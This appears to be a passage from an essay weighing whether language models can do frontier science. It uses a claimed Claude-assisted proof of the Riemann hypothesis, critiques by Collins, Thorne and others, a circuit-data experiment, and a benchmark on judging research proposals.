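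Alpöge's guidance mattered too. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge was already combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested how long a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument should be. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude could have chosen the approach by itself, but Alpöge didn't know the later steps, so he could not have given them to Claude.

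Nobody has yet understood the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Zador suggests that we feel we understand a theory when it is small enough to fit in our heads. A 17-million-line proof might contain a short central idea, or it might be a huge number of separate steps that happen to reach the goal. Alpöge says the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of similar functions. That is some evidence of a reusable idea. Using the method to solve a very different problem would be stronger evidence.

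### Can a model do frontier science?

These proofs are compatible with Collins's sceptical position in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as mathematics and some of molecular biology, where people already agree on what the objects are and what counts as a result. At the frontier of science, he argues, researchers have to settle these things among themselves, and they invent new language to do so. Because language belongs to communities, he concludes, a system that doesn't take part in a scientific community can't make a discovery of this kind.

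Collins illustrates the difference with BACON, a program from the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work from raw observations and separate the data from the noise.

In another example, from *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. It was professionally written by a physics professor, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. Collins and Thorne attribute this largely to tacit knowledge, which experts pick up by talking to one another. They argue that an LLM is unreliable where a scientific consensus has not yet formed, because it learns from written text.

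Collins and Thorne's example supports their case less than it seems to. They list eight reasons for ignoring the paper, and five concern the author's record or other articles, the journal's obscurity, or who cites whom. A model with access to a database could look most of this up, though it would still have to judge how much self-citation is too much. Collins and Thorne also say that LLMs "cannot or do not currently" have access to experts' conversations, but "cannot" is a much stronger claim than "do not currently". They count emails and text messages between colleagues as part of the conversation, and a laboratory could let a model read and join these exchanges.

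Collins and Thorne also discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another that hides nothing. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on a version that Colin Fraser had altered to make the usual answer wrong. LLMs solved it about a year later. Collins and Thorne credit this to new online discussion of the altered puzzle or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. They wrote another version, found that models' answers to it were very different from people's, and predicted that models would soon catch up on that too.

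Their explanation may be right about that puzzle. But no result could count against their view if they take every failure as evidence that models lack intelligence and attribute every later success to changes in the training text. A fairer test would give older and newer models altered puzzles that nobody had published. If the newer models did better, discussion of those puzzles could not be the reason. Such discussion can't explain the Riemann proof either, because no solution was online for the model to learn from.

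The claim about new language is harder to test. Proofs in Lean contain definitions as well as theorems, and a model that writes a useful new definition has introduced a term without a community. But Collins would presumably ask whether other people adopt it, and mathematicians are still working out what Alpöge's proof contains. His objection is a reasonable warning against inferring success in experimental science from success in mathematics, but it gives less reason to think that a model working alongside scientists could never contribute to their language.

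*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a different reason why models can't make scientific breakthroughs. According to the paper, LLMs have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and deduction (deriving what follows from given statements), but they are "structurally incapable" of the creative kind of abduction, which means inventing a cause to explain a surprising result. Einstein did this by imagining physical situations. The researcher Zahavy proposes giving AI simulations in which it could try similar experiments, such as cutting the cable of a lift, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*.

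LLMs can clearly do simpler forms of abduction. When GPT-3.5 worked out from distances that City 50337 was Paris, it found a hidden cause for its data. But it had already learned about Paris, so the result doesn't show that a model could invent something like the principle of relativity. The Riemann proof doesn't show this either, because Alpöge and Claude were not trying to explain a surprising observation.

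### A boundary set by training data

Some critics make a more general claim, that models can't get past a boundary set by their training data. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, state it unusually precisely. In their view, LLMs can't generate valid scientific data for a task that meets any of three conditions:

- It requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data.
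- It requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training do not encode.
- It requires information from after the training data ends.

Kimuya and colleagues tested an LLM on an electrical circuit whose behaviour is rarely described in textbooks. The LLM wrote programs to generate measurements of a short circuit protected by diodes, first with basic information and then with the full experimental procedure, and the researchers compared the results with real measurements. With the full procedure, the generated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves linearly, so they missed the nonlinear behaviour that the experiment was about. The generated data also fitted Ohm's law too closely, with a typical discrepancy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real data.

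The missing nonlinear behaviour is a real failure. The perfect fit is less informative, because 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ is about the size of a computer's rounding error. A program that calculates resistance by dividing voltage by current will always agree with Ohm's law to that precision, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. No physicist could know the exact noise of a particular sensor without measuring it. A test on one circuit also can't establish that all LLMs fail on all such tasks, regardless of the prompt.

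The conditions are also too broad or too vague. Models already handle many inputs that probably lie outside the convex hull of their training data. Nobody can know about later events without being told, and a prompt can tell a model about them. It is also unclear what the learned correlations encode. If they encode only what the training text states, the Riemann proof shows that models can reason beyond them. If they encode anything a model can derive from that text, no success could refute the claim. The Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that were in the training data, but every theorem people have proved also follows from axioms.

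Models depend on their training data, and they often get worse as inputs become less like it, as they did with long sums. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence for the stronger claim that there is a boundary they can't cross.

### Judging research proposals

Proving a theorem and deciding which research is worth doing are different skills. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 95% of the time, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

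One likely reason is that good feedback is scarce. A checker can verify a proof in minutes, but a research proposal may take years to succeed or fail, and experts disagree about it in the meantime. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams suggests models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, since a wedding plan is hard to score automatically.

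A mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis would probably also be good at judging which mathematical projects were worth pursuing, because people usually develop the two abilities together. *TASTE* suggests that a model's proofs are weaker evidence of good research judgement than a person's, although it is about AI safety and doesn't show how well models judge mathematical projects.
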